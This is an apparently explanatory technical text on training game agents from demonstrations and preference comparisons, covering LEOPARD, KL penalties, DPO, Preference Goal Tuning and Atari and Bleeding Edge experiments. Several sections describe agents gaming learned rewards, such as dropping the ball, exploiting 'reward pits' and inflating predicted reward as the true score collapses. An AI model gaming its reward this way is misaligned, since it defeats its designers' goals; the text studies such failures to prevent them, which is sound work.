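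Suppose there are two demonstrations, the first better than the second, and three agent episodes. The reward model currently gives the demonstrations totals of 3 and 2 and the agent episodes 1, 0 and −1, and $\beta$ is 1. The first demonstration competes with all four other episodes:

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^2 + e^1 + e^0 + e^{-1}} \approx 0.64$$

The second demonstration is compared only with the three agent episodes, so its factor is also about 0.64. The agent episodes are not ranked above anything and add no factors, so $P \approx 0.64 \times 0.64 \approx 0.41$ and the loss is 0.89. Suppose the agent then finds a loophole that raises the total reward for its first episode from 1 to 4. The two factors fall to 0.24 and 0.12, and the loss rises to 3.57. Training reduces the loss by lowering the reward for the loophole and raising the reward for what the demonstrations show.

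If a negative demonstration had a total reward of −2, the original three agent episodes could be compared with it. Their factors would be 0.95, 0.88 and 0.73, and training would push the demonstration's reward further below theirs.

Brown and colleagues prove that if the loss is below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the reward model ranks every ordered pair correctly. This condition is hard to meet with a lot of data because the loss is summed over all comparisons. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 in each of 1,000 comparisons has a loss of about 10.

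In each of eight rounds, LEOPARD collects comparisons, fits the reward model and trains the agent. It adds the new agent episodes to the ordering each time, always below the positive demonstrations. Like automatic labels, this ranking is wrong if the agent becomes better than its demonstrator. In Cliff Walking, a grid game in which a wrong step loses 100 points, the agent's episodes could be as bad as the negative demonstrations, so the researchers stopped ranking those two groups against each other.

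### How LEOPARD performed

The other tasks were Lunar Lander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and Half Cheetah and Ant, in which simulated robots learn to run. All the feedback was synthetic. Agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations, and a program supplied the comparisons, with occasional mistakes. Each result averages 16 training runs with different random seeds.

One rival method used inverse reinforcement learning on the demonstrations and then refined the reward model with comparisons. The other came from *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (2023). In adversarial imitation, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the agent learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. The 2023 method trains the discriminator on comparisons as well. Brown and colleagues tried several training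 lengths for each rival, and the table shows the best result in each task, where higher scores are better.

| Task | LEOPARD | Inverse reinforcement learning, then comparisons | Adversarial imitation with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 |

LEOPARD won every task by a wide margin, but the test favoured it. The researchers set the amount of feedback to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, and they left out the adversarial method's own ways of exploring and choosing comparisons. They also excluded very bad runs in Cliff Walking, which removed two of LEOPARD's 16 runs and seven of the runs behind the 1 in the table. The adversarial method has done better elsewhere. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026)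 adapted it to generate difficult traffic for training a simulated car. The car then crashed in 29 percent of tests, compared with 34 percent after training on replayed traffic.

With demonstrations alone, LEOPARD scored highest in three tasks. In Cliff Walking, inverse reinforcement learning scored 849 and LEOPARD 580, though the results varied so much that the difference may be due to chance.

Brown and colleagues also varied the kinds of feedback that LEOPARD received. When they combined kinds, all of them shared a limited feedback budget, so adding one kind meant using less of another.

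| Feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Positive demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Comparisons and positive demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Positive and negative demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

Positive demonstrations alone were best in Lunar Lander and Ant. Adding comparisons raised the average score in the other two tasks, but by less than the uncertainty in the results. Negative demonstrations appeared to help in Cliff Walking, where avoiding one disaster matters a great deal, but clearly hurt performance in the two robot tasks. The paper describes the full mixture of feedback types as best in Cliff Walking, but its table of final scores does not show this. The evidence for mixing feedback types is therefore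 weaker than the evidence for LEOPARD's method of mixing them. Combining comparisons with positive demonstrations is a reasonable default because it never performed badly, but the experiments used no human annotators and included no games played from pixels.

### Finding the steps that decided a comparison

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, demonstrations can also help identify which moments in a clip mattered. The standard formula adds up the rewards in a clip with equal weight, although one or two moments may have decided the annotator's answer. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the learned rewards were often nearly flat within a clip. To correct this, they give more weight to steps that resemble a demonstration.

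For each step $t$ in a compared clip, a program finds the most similar combination of situation and action in the demonstrations and measures the distance $d_t$ to it. The weight of the step is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\lambda}}{\sum_{s} e^{-d_s/\lambda}}$$

where the sum covers all steps $s$ in the clip and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the weights differ. With three steps at distances of 0.1, 1 and 2 and $\lambda = 0.7$, the weights are about 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05. The reward model then learns from the comparison as usual, but with the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t r_t$ for each clip.

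Gao and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with one demonstration and 100 or 200 synthetic comparisons. The agents learned from fixed recordings and could not practise. With 200 comparisons, the arm swept an object to its target in 75 percent of attempts, compared with 23 percent for equal weights. For closing a box, the figures were 41 and 2 percent. The method had the highest average in six of the eight tasks. It also did well in the two tasks that the researchers tried with 200 answers from real people.

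Cloning the policy first and then using comparisons did not consistently improve on comparisons alone. This is weak evidence about the Atari procedure, because a single demonstration makes a poor clone, and an agent that cannot practise gets no new experience from a better starting policy. Automatic labels helped in some tasks, but in five of the eight they gave worse results with 200 comparisons than with 100. Gao and colleagues suspect that the automatic labels conflicted with the real comparisons, though most of the drops were small compared with the variation between runs.

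A moment's similarity to a demonstration is an imperfect guide to its importance. If a car crashes in one clip, the crash probably decided the comparison, but it looks nothing like good driving and would get little weight. Similarity is also easier to measure for a robot arm, whose position is a short list of numbers, than for a game screen, where two similar situations may differ in thousands of pixels. A game agent would probably need to compare the cloned policy's internal features instead of pixels.

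## Improving the cloned policy with the learned reward

Once the reward model is trained, reinforcement learning can use it to improve the cloned policy. One of the simplest rules for doing this is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. After a run $\tau$ with learned reward $\hat r(\tau)$, it adjusts the policy to reduce the loss

$$L_{\text{RL}} = -\hat r(\tau) \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

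This is the cloning loss, except that the actions come from the agent's own run instead of a person's, and the reward multiplies the sum. The agent copies a run with a reward of 1 as it would copy a demonstration, and it learns nothing from a run with a reward of 0.

Human play affects this training only through the policy's starting weights. The agent can therefore become better than its demonstrators, but it can also forget what they taught it or find behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

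### How training can undo the clone

One network controls the agent in every situation, so an update that improves play on the first level can change what the agent does on the tenth. Cloning avoids this problem when the recordings contain both levels. In reinforcement learning, the agent practises only the situations its current play reaches, so training does not correct any play that gets worse in other situations.

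Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed this in NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. Their starting policy imitated AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, rather than human players. It had learned from 115 billion steps of the bot's play, scored just over 5,000 points and rarely left the first level. When the researchers trained it on the game's score without any safeguard against forgetting, it got worse and did not recover. The agent turned to strategies that earned points sooner and forgot how to solve one of the deeper levels, a block-pushing puzzle that gives no immediate points.

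Reinforcement learning can also exploit errors in a learned reward. The reward model was trained on clips of the clone's play, so its scores for very different behaviour are guesses, and some may be too high. In Bleeding Edge, for example, a reward model might learn to recognise a run to the left launch pad by a particular wall beside it. An agent could then earn a high reward by standing in front of a similar wall elsewhere.

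Jelley and colleagues describe this kind of reward hacking as a common failure and suggest two responses. One is to keep the policy close to the clone. The other is to collect comparisons of the bad behaviour, retrain the reward model and continue. The developers of the language model Llama 2 went through five versions of its reward model.

### Keeping a cloning loss

The most direct way to prevent forgetting is to continue cloning during reinforcement learning:

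$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{BC}}$$

Here $L_{\text{BC}}$ is the cloning loss on recorded play and $\lambda$ sets its weight. DQfD's margin loss has the same purpose in agents that learn action values.

The cloning loss protects skills in every situation the recordings cover, including those the agent no longer reaches. But it also pulls the agent towards the demonstrators' mistakes, so giving the loss a large weight can stop the agent from outperforming the demonstrators. The loss doesn't directly protect against reward hacking in situations the recordings don't cover.

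Wołczyk and colleagues used a variant in which an extra loss trains the agent to match the starting policy's action probabilities instead of the recorded actions. They tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, starting from an agent that had practised only from Room 7 onwards and then had to play the whole game. With the extra loss, the agent learned faster and scored higher than with ordinary training. The difference appeared after about 20 million steps, when the agent began to reach Room 7 and could use its old skills again.

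### A KL penalty towards the clone

A KL penalty compares the new policy with a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the clone. For a situation $s$, the *KL divergence* between their action probabilities is

$$D(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. The agent then maximises the expected value of

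$$\sum_t \gamma^t \left[\hat r_t - \beta D(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})(s_t)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) points out that, without a discount, penalising every step in this way is equivalent to penalising the divergence between the two policies' distributions over complete runs.

The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives for language models. Applied to complete runs of a game in which the agent's actions alone determine what happens, it becomes

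$$\pi^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{\hat r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore keeps the clone's behaviour but gives more weight to runs with higher rewards.

Suppose a clone goes to the left pad in 25 percent of runs, the middle pad in 50 percent and the right pad in 25 percent. The reward is 1 for the left pad and 0 for the others. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy goes left in 48 percent of runs. With $\beta = 0.5$ it goes left in 71 percent, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost always does.

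Now suppose the clone also stumbles on a trick once in a million runs, and the reward model wrongly gives the trick a reward of 3. If an agent trained on reward alone found the trick, it would use it every time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy uses it about once in 6,400 runs. With $\beta = 0.1$, it uses the trick in more than 99.9 percent of runs. The penalty can therefore stop reward hacking, but a penalty weak enough to let the agent follow its reward closely may also let it exploit the reward model's mistakes.

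The formula also implies that the best policy gives zero probability to any run to which the clone gives zero probability, so optimising with this penalty cannot add behaviour that the clone lacks.

A KL penalty usually applies in the situations that the agent reaches during training, whereas a cloning loss applies in recorded ones. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) uses such a penalty to keep simulated drivers close to a clone of human driving while they train for 20 billion steps. The clone therefore guides them even in situations missing from the human recordings, where it may be unreliable.

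Wołczyk and colleagues found that in NetHack, a KL penalty applied in the situations the agent visited worked best, raising the score from about 5,000 to more than 10,000 points. The extra loss on stored situations also beat the starting policy, but by less. In Montezuma's Revenge, the KL penalty failed because the starting policy had never seen the early rooms, and the penalty taught the agent to copy that policy's meaningless behaviour there. A policy cloned from complete games is closer to the NetHack case, but if the recordings cover only part of a game, a cloning loss on those recordings is probably safer.

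The order of the two policies in the divergence also affects which behavior the penalty discourages most. Putting the new policy first, as in the formula above, heavily penalizes the agent for often taking an action that the clone almost never takes, which is more useful against reward hacking. Putting the clone first heavily penalizes the agent for abandoning an action that the clone takes often, which is more useful against forgetting. The NetHack and driving experiments both put the reference policy first.

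### How strong should the penalty be?

A recent experiment in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee shows how much the training settings can matter. In *Faynt*, Janati, Kuzmin and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate human play from about 840,000 games, then trained them further by reinforcement learning with PPO, a method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward came from the game, mainly from damage and lost lives, and used no human judgments.

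The researchers first trained their smaller policy, which has 10 million parameters, with a KL penalty of weight 0.1. It won only 10 of 102 matches against three strong agents, and longer training brought no clear improvement. In a second run, they cut the weight to 0.003 and added a KL penalty of the same weight in the opposite direction. The resulting policy won 240 of 244 same-character games against fourteen released agents, including those three.

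The smaller penalty may have helped, but the researchers also gave the reward more weight in the loss, made the agent look further ahead, stopped training against the game's built-in opponent and added a penalty on the size of each policy change. Two similar runs with KL weights of 0.01 and 0.03 also improved a great deal. The opponents had built-in reaction delays of 21 or 24 frames, while the new policy had none. However, it also won all 68 games against a version of one opponent without the delay.

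Janati and colleagues could loosen the penalty safely because the game's reward measured what they wanted. With a learned reward, loosening the penalty would give the agent more freedom to exploit the reward's errors. A sensible way to choose the penalty's strength is to try several values and have people compare the resulting play, since the weakest penalty will usually score highest on the learned reward.

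### Changing only part of the network

Designers can also protect the clone by freezing most of its weights. If the layers that recognise objects and remember recent events stay fixed, training can change which actions the agent chooses but not how it represents the game. Freezing these layers also reduces the computation needed for training. However, a small trainable part may be unable to produce the desired behaviour, and training it can still make the agent forget useful actions.

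A softer version lets every weight change but penalises changes to the ones that mattered most to the original policy. Wołczyk and colleagues found that this usually beat ordinary reinforcement learning but did worse than keeping a cloning loss. In NetHack, the agent's play deteriorated after a while.

### The Bleeding Edge experiment

Jelley and colleagues combined several of these choices to make their Bleeding Edge agent always use the same launch pad.

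The 9,875 hours of human play came from 71,940 recordings of individual players in 8,788 matches. The cloned policy was a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, with 103 million parameters. It took the last 32 frames as input, about three seconds of play, and controlled 12 buttons and two joysticks. It reached a pad in only 56 percent of test episodes. The researchers suggest this was partly because the test differed from the recordings. The test used only one of the game's thirteen characters, and each episode began with no earlier frames for the policy to use.

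They then continued cloning on 300 chosen recordings, 100 for each pad, all showing the right character reaching a pad. This raised the success rate to 89 percent and spread the runs more evenly across the pads. A network trained on those 300 recordings alone failed in about 20 percent of episodes. When it missed a pad and hit the wall behind, it kept running into the wall. The researchers saw the agent that had first learned from the large collection turn round and reach the pad, although none of the 300 recordings showed such a recovery. The agent had apparently learned how to correct mistakes from the large collection.

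Next, the fine-tuned policy played 1,000 episodes, and the synthetic annotator compared them. The reward model learned to predict the annotator's answers well from only about 100 comparisons, so reward errors were a minor problem in this task.

Finally, the researchers ran the policy for 9,600 new episodes, about a day of game time, and updated its weights after every 16. They used REINFORCE to train only the small output network that turns the transformer's features into actions. They tried a KL penalty but found it unnecessary, probably because the frozen layers already limited how far the policy could move. A harder task with a less accurate reward model might still need one.

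#### Why the right pad was harder

When the left pad was the target, the agent learned to reach it consistently, even with a reward model trained on only 100 comparisons. More comparisons generally led to better results. When the right pad was the target, success rose to only about 40 percent after the same amount of training.

The two tasks looked equally difficult, but the fine-tuned policy had lost some of the clone's variety. The agent could start at any of four points, two on each side. Its successful runs to the left pad came fairly evenly from all four, but only 1 percent of its successful runs to the right pad started on the right. When the agent started on the right, as it did in half of all episodes, it almost never reached the right pad and so earned almost no high rewards to learn from. An agent that succeeded only from the left-hand starting points could reach the right pad in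 at most 50 percent of episodes.

To check this explanation, Jelley and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original clone, which had not had the extra cloning on 300 recordings. It took more varied routes and learned to go left and right more equally. But it started with a lower success rate, learned more slowly and finished with a lower success rate than the fine-tuned policy achieved for the left pad. The extra cloning on chosen recordings had made the agent more competent but less able to discover some useful behaviour.

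Wagenmaker and colleagues describe this problem with a measure they call *demonstrator action coverage*. A policy has coverage $\gamma$ (not the discount factor here) if it gives every action at least $\gamma$ times the probability that the demonstrator gives it. With coverage of 0.1, the agent may need ten times as many attempts as the demonstrator to try a particular action. Poor coverage does not show up in an average success rate, so designers should also check success from each starting point before reinforcement learning begins.

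#### Cloning the best-rated episodes first

Jelley and colleagues solved the right-pad problem by adding a stage they call *preference fine-tuning*. They used the learned reward to score the 1,000 episodes from which the comparisons had been drawn, then cloned the top 20 percent. They then continued reinforcement learning from the new policy.

With this extra stage, the agent learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same 9,600 episodes. Training towards the left pad was also faster with every reward model the researchers tried. Cloning the best episodes was not enough by itself, but it made the desired behaviour common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Since hardly any successful runs to the right pad began on the right-hand side, the policy probably learned something general about heading for that pad from the other starting points.

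This stage takes little extra work because it reuses the agent's existing episodes and reward model. However, it reduces variety again. If the reward model gives high scores to a trick in the original episodes, cloning the best-rated fifth will teach the new policy that trick before anyone has watched it play.

The experiment shows that the method can turn a varied clone into a specialist with very little feedback. But the task was short and had a clear outcome, and the comparisons contained no mistakes, so it doesn't show how well the method would teach a subtle playing style that people disagree about.

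### Training directly on comparisons

Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta \log Z$$

A policy therefore implies a reward for each run, which depends on how much more likely the run is under that policy than under the clone. DPO puts this implied reward into the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred run $\tau_w$ and a rejected run $\tau_l$, the $\log Z$ terms cancel, leaving the loss

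$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. In a game, the probability of a run also depends on how the game responds to each action. Those responses follow the same rules under both policies, so they cancel as well. Only the probabilities of the agent's actions remain, and the program can add up their logarithms step by step.

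At the start of training, the new policy equals the clone, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then makes the preferred run 1.5 times as likely and the rejected run half as likely. With $\beta = 0.6$, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes $0.6 \ln 3 \approx 0.66$ and the loss falls to 0.42.

DPO is simpler than training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning. It also needs no new play during training, which matters when a commercial game runs only at normal speed. Comparing the policy with the clone acts as a built-in KL penalty. But the policy learns only from runs that someone has already compared, so it cannot discover a better strategy unless the designers collect new runs and repeat the process.

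In DPO, the $\log Z$ terms cancel only if both runs begin in the same situation, which is hard to arrange in many games. DPO also treats the winning run's actions as better even if that run won because it had an easier start.

Long episodes are also hard to learn from. If the new policy makes every action in a 200-step episode 1 percent more likely, the whole episode becomes about seven times as likely. Most of those actions may not have affected the result, but DPO changes the probabilities of all of them.

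In *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, Heyang Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the actions that matter. Their agents were language models that carried out household tasks in a text-based world, shopped on a simulated website and queried databases. The researchers split each demonstration into groups of actions, such as finding an apple or opening a fridge. For each group, the cloned policy generated an alternative from the same starting point. The training loss applied DPO to complete episodes, to these groups and to what followed each single step, and it included a cloning loss throughout training.

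With a 7-billion-parameter model, cloning averaged 60.9 across the three environments. DPO on complete episodes raised this to 63.5, and the combined method reached 67.3. Removing the action groups hurt the combined method more than removing either of the other two kinds of comparison. The success or failure of each task determined the preferences, so human disagreement did not affect them.

Comparing action groups may also suit long games, but it requires returning to a point mid-episode to try other actions. Simulators that can save and restore their state allow this, but not every commercial game does.

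### Preference Goal Tuning in Minecraft

*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) uses a DPO-type loss while keeping the policy frozen. Some Minecraft agents receive a *goal vector*, a list of numbers that specifies the policy's task. GROOT derives this vector from a video of the task, and STEVE-1 can derive it from a text instruction. An instruction that seems clear to a person may still produce a poor vector, so the method searches for a better one.

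In the paper's May 2026 version, the procedure works as follows.

1. Turn an initial instruction or video into a goal vector.
2. Let the frozen policy play with that vector, and select good and bad episodes.
3. Adjust the vector so that the good episodes become more likely and the bad ones less likely, compared with the original vector.
4. Collect new episodes with the adjusted vector and repeat if necessary.

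The vector has 512 numbers, while GROOT has 86 million parameters. Training cannot damage the policy, and each task has its own vector, so learning one task cannot erase another. The method needs little data. Its description mentions around 100 episodes per task, although the paper's list of settings gives 180 good and 180 bad ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 17 short tasks, including collecting wood, crafting and mining obsidian. Performance rose by an average of 72.0 percent for GROOT and 81.6 percent for STEVE-1, relative to their scores before tuning. A few tasks with very low starting scores raise these averages. In one, GROOT's success rate rose from 1.2 to 7.4 percent, a gain of 517 percent. The median gain was 34 percent for GROOT and 30 percent for STEVE-1. STEVE-1's figures exclude two tasks in which it never succeeded, before or after tuning. Like reinforcement learning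 from a clone, the method needs some successful behaviour to build on.

#### How it compares with changing the whole policy

On six tasks, Zhao and colleagues compared tuning GROOT's goal vector with applying the same kind of training to the whole policy. They tested each method in the training worlds and in worlds where they had changed features such as the landscape, the starting position, the available tool or the location of an object.

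Neither approach was consistently better in the familiar worlds. Training the whole policy raised success at mining obsidian from 42.0 to 62.2 percent, while tuning the vector raised it to 57.2 percent. In the changed worlds, tuning the vector was better in all six tasks, by an average of 13.4 percent according to the paper. Success at mining obsidian in those worlds was 8.2 percent with the tuned vector, 6.0 percent with the fully trained policy and 4.2 percent with the original policy.

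Full training generalised less well than vector tuning, which the paper plausibly attributes to full training memorising details of particular worlds. Full training still beat the original policy in all six changed-world tests, so it did not destroy the policy's existing ability to generalise. Other methods that train few parameters beat vector tuning in two of the six changed-world tasks, so limiting the amount of change may matter more than changing the goal vector in particular.

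Most of the comparisons came from a program that used game rewards to label the highest-scoring episodes good and the lowest-scoring ones bad. Human judges supplied the preferences for only one task, climbing a hill, with 40 good and 40 bad episodes. The tuned agent's skill was rated 26.0, compared with 24.8 for the original, but each rating had an uncertainty of about 0.9. The experiment provides good evidence that a small vector can steer a cloned game policy, but very little evidence about learning from people.

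### When cloning good episodes works

Zhao and colleagues also tried cloning only the good episodes, which worked poorly. When they changed only GROOT's goal vector, cloning lowered success at mining obsidian from 42.0 to 18.2 percent, while the DPO loss raised it to 57.2 percent. In a task involving a pumpkin, cloning lowered success from 48.3 to 45.4 percent, and the DPO loss raised it to 57.8 percent. Training the whole policy to clone the good episodes was no more successful, so the small size of the goal vector does not explain the failure.

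Jelley and colleagues used almost the same technique in Bleeding Edge, and it helped. One likely reason is that the good and bad episodes there differed more clearly. If an agent goes left in half its episodes and right in the other half, and only the left episodes count as good, cloning the good ones teaches the agent to go left every time.

In many Minecraft tasks, good and bad episodes may contain mostly the same behaviour. Suppose an agent uses two ways of searching equally often, and one succeeds in 50 percent of episodes and the other in 40 percent. The better method then appears in 56 percent of the successful episodes, so cloning them raises the agent's success rate only from 45 to 45.6 percent. DPO also learns from the failures, in which the worse method is more common, so it can keep moving the policy towards the better method.

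Zhao and colleagues give a similar explanation, that cloning good episodes does not discourage common but poor behaviour. This explains a small gain better than it explains the large drop for obsidian. The policy may also have fitted accidental details of the few good episodes, but the experiments did not test this.

The cloning stage also served different purposes. In Bleeding Edge, it only had to make the desired runs more common before 9,600 episodes of reinforcement learning, whereas in Minecraft the researchers expected it to produce the final agent. Gao and colleagues' results for text-based agents are an intermediate case, since cloning selected successful episodes raised the average score from 60.9 to 62.2, but DPO raised it more.

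An agent can learn more from good episodes when they come from players better than itself. Janati and colleagues continued cloning on human Melee games with increasing emphasis on highly ranked winners. Before any reinforcement learning, their larger policy's win rate against existing agents rose from 45.4 to 80.9 percent. The smaller policy, which also learned to match the larger one's action probabilities, improved from 32.2 to 69.7 percent. Not all of this came from choosing better players, since both policies also trained for longer and at a lower learning rate. But the policies could learn new skills from those games, whereas an agent that clones its own best episodes can only do more often what it already does.

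## What demonstrations and comparisons each added in Atari games, and how agents exploited the learned reward

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues ran the full procedure in nine Atari games, then repeated it with parts left out, which showed separately what the demonstrations and the comparisons contributed. They also tested what happens if annotators stop judging while an agent keeps learning.

### The training loop

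An expert game tester recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training then went as follows.

1. The agent learned from the demonstrations alone.
2. The cloned policy played, and the annotator compared up to 500 pairs of clips from its play. In some experiments, a program added automatic labels that ranked demonstration clips above the clone's.
3. The reward model trained on these answers.
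4. The agent trained on the demonstrations again, because parts of its loss need a reward for every recorded step and the reward model had produced only small random numbers the first time.
5. The agent played 100,000 steps, nearly two hours of game time, and learned from the reward model's output. The annotator compared randomly chosen clips from this play, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far.
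6. Step 5 ran 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

The agent kept up to a million of its own recent steps in memory, but not their rewards. Each time it reused a step, it calculated the reward with the current reward model. When new comparisons improved the reward model, the agent therefore also learned from more accurate rewards for its old steps.

The researchers compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with comparisons and automatic labels. They tested every set-up except imitation alone with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 answers. The answers usually came from a synthetic annotator, and they ran each experiment three times.

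The rate of questions halved over the first 5 million steps and ended at one eleventh of its initial value. With the largest budget, that works out to about 50 answers per round early in training and about five at the end.

Six of the nine games had already appeared in the 2017 experiments with comparisons. The researchers added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because an agent exploring at random rarely scores points in them.

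### What the demonstrations added

The table shows average scores with 6,800 synthetic comparisons. In the last column, the agent learned from demonstrations and the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
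| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Demonstrations helped most in the games that are hard to explore. Without them, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra comparisons did not help in Hero. In Q*bert, agents did better with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one episode, was enough to improve performance significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

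In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert averaged only 641 points, and agents without demonstrations easily beat that. Agents with demonstrations also beat the expert, but the cloning loss kept training them to imitate the expert's driving. More comparisons raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations.

Ibarz and colleagues tried to solve this by gradually removing the cloning loss during training. The change improved the Enduro score but lowered the scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still depended on the demonstrations. This suggests removing the loss only after the agent has become better than its demonstrator. Without a true score, a designer could check this by asking people to compare the agent's play with the demonstrator's.

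Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed across the games. To compare games, the researchers scaled scores from 0 for random play to 1 for the best result in any set-up. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score in any game was higher than the median score across games with 6,800 comparisons alone. At 750 answers an hour, 3,400 comparisons take about four and a half hours. Recording the demonstrations took between 12 and 84 minutes per game, for a total of under six hours, compared with nine hours for 6,800 comparisons.

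The reinforcement learning algorithm also affected how useful demonstrations appeared to be. The agents in the 2017 experiments, which used a different algorithm and no demonstrations, scored about 13,000 in Q*bert with 5,500 synthetic comparisons, close to the 14,000 that the 2018 agents reached with demonstrations. In Beam Rider, the 2017 agents scored about 10,000, more than twice the best 2018 score in the table, but in Enduro they scored 0. The evidence for demonstrations is therefore strongest in the hard exploration games, where agents without them made no progress.

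### What the comparisons added

Ibarz and colleagues give several counts of how often their method, which combines demonstrations with comparisons, beat imitation. In the results section, they report that it did so in eight of the nine games, all except Private Eye, and in six games it did so in every condition, including the smallest budget. In the discussion section, they report seven of nine games with "about 1000 comparisons", which presumably refers to the budget of 1,133. They also give seven in the abstract, but don't mention a budget there.

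In Private Eye, comparisons seriously damaged the cloned policy unless the researchers added automatic labels. Most comparisons in this game are ties, so reinforcement learning can change a good policy with little guidance. Automatic labels always favour the demonstration, so they inform the reward model even when neither clip contains points.

The agent beat the expert's average score in Breakout, Enduro and Pong, although the paper counts only Enduro and Pong as superhuman. It stayed far below the expert in most other games, and the learned reward was not always the main reason. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on the true score reached only 4,640 points, compared with the expert's 33,220, so even a perfect reward model might not have helped much.

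In Hero, by contrast, the agent scored about 35,000 with the learned reward and 106,000 with the true score, while the expert averaged 71,023. The learned reward also held the agent back in Seaquest, because its penalty for failing to surface was weak and the comparisons did not show how much more valuable rescuing divers was than shooting enemies.

The comparison deliberately favors the true score, because the agent trained on it received a reward at every step, while the annotator judged less than 1 percent of the play. Even so, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher in Pong and Private Eye.

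### Why human answers often worked less well

The researchers repeated the experiment with 3,400 and 6,800 answers from human annotators, who were contractors with no experience in reinforcement learning. Their answers worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games and better in Beam Rider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

To find out why, Ibarz and colleagues added up the true score and the learned reward over the same stretches of trained agents' play. If the reward model is accurate, plotting one total against the other gives a straight line. In Q*bert, the reward model trained on human answers did not distinguish between covering one tile and two over 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. Over 1,000 steps, a little more than a minute, the learned reward matched the true score well. This short-term imprecision did little harm to the agent's play.

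Between 5 and 10 percent of the human answers were wrong, which caused some of the trouble. When the researchers added errors at similar rates to the synthetic answers, performance fell a little in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. Informative comparisons are rare in that game, which may be why each mistake does more damage.

The annotators also coached the agent, against their instructions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator penalised deaths, although the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. When points are rare and moving is dangerous, an agent can earn the most reward by standing still if the reward penalises death.

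In Pong and Breakout, the annotator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the next one was easy to hit. The annotator never wanted this, but each short clip of a successful hit looked like good play.

Annotators also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits". For example, an agent rewarded for walking towards a key can earn that reward repeatedly by stepping back and approaching again, without ever picking up the key.

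The researchers think coaching, though sometimes harmful, probably explains why human answers were better in Beam Rider. But each game had only one training run with human answers, so the exact differences are uncertain, and the examples of what went wrong are more informative than the scores.

### The frozen-reward test

An agent can succeed with a poor reward model, because the model may work only for the behaviour that the agent happened to show during training. Ibarz and colleagues tested for this by freezing the reward model from the best run in each game and using it to train a new agent from scratch.

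The new agent did not do significantly better than the original agents in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step, which should have made its task easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the predicted reward rose sharply while the true score collapsed.

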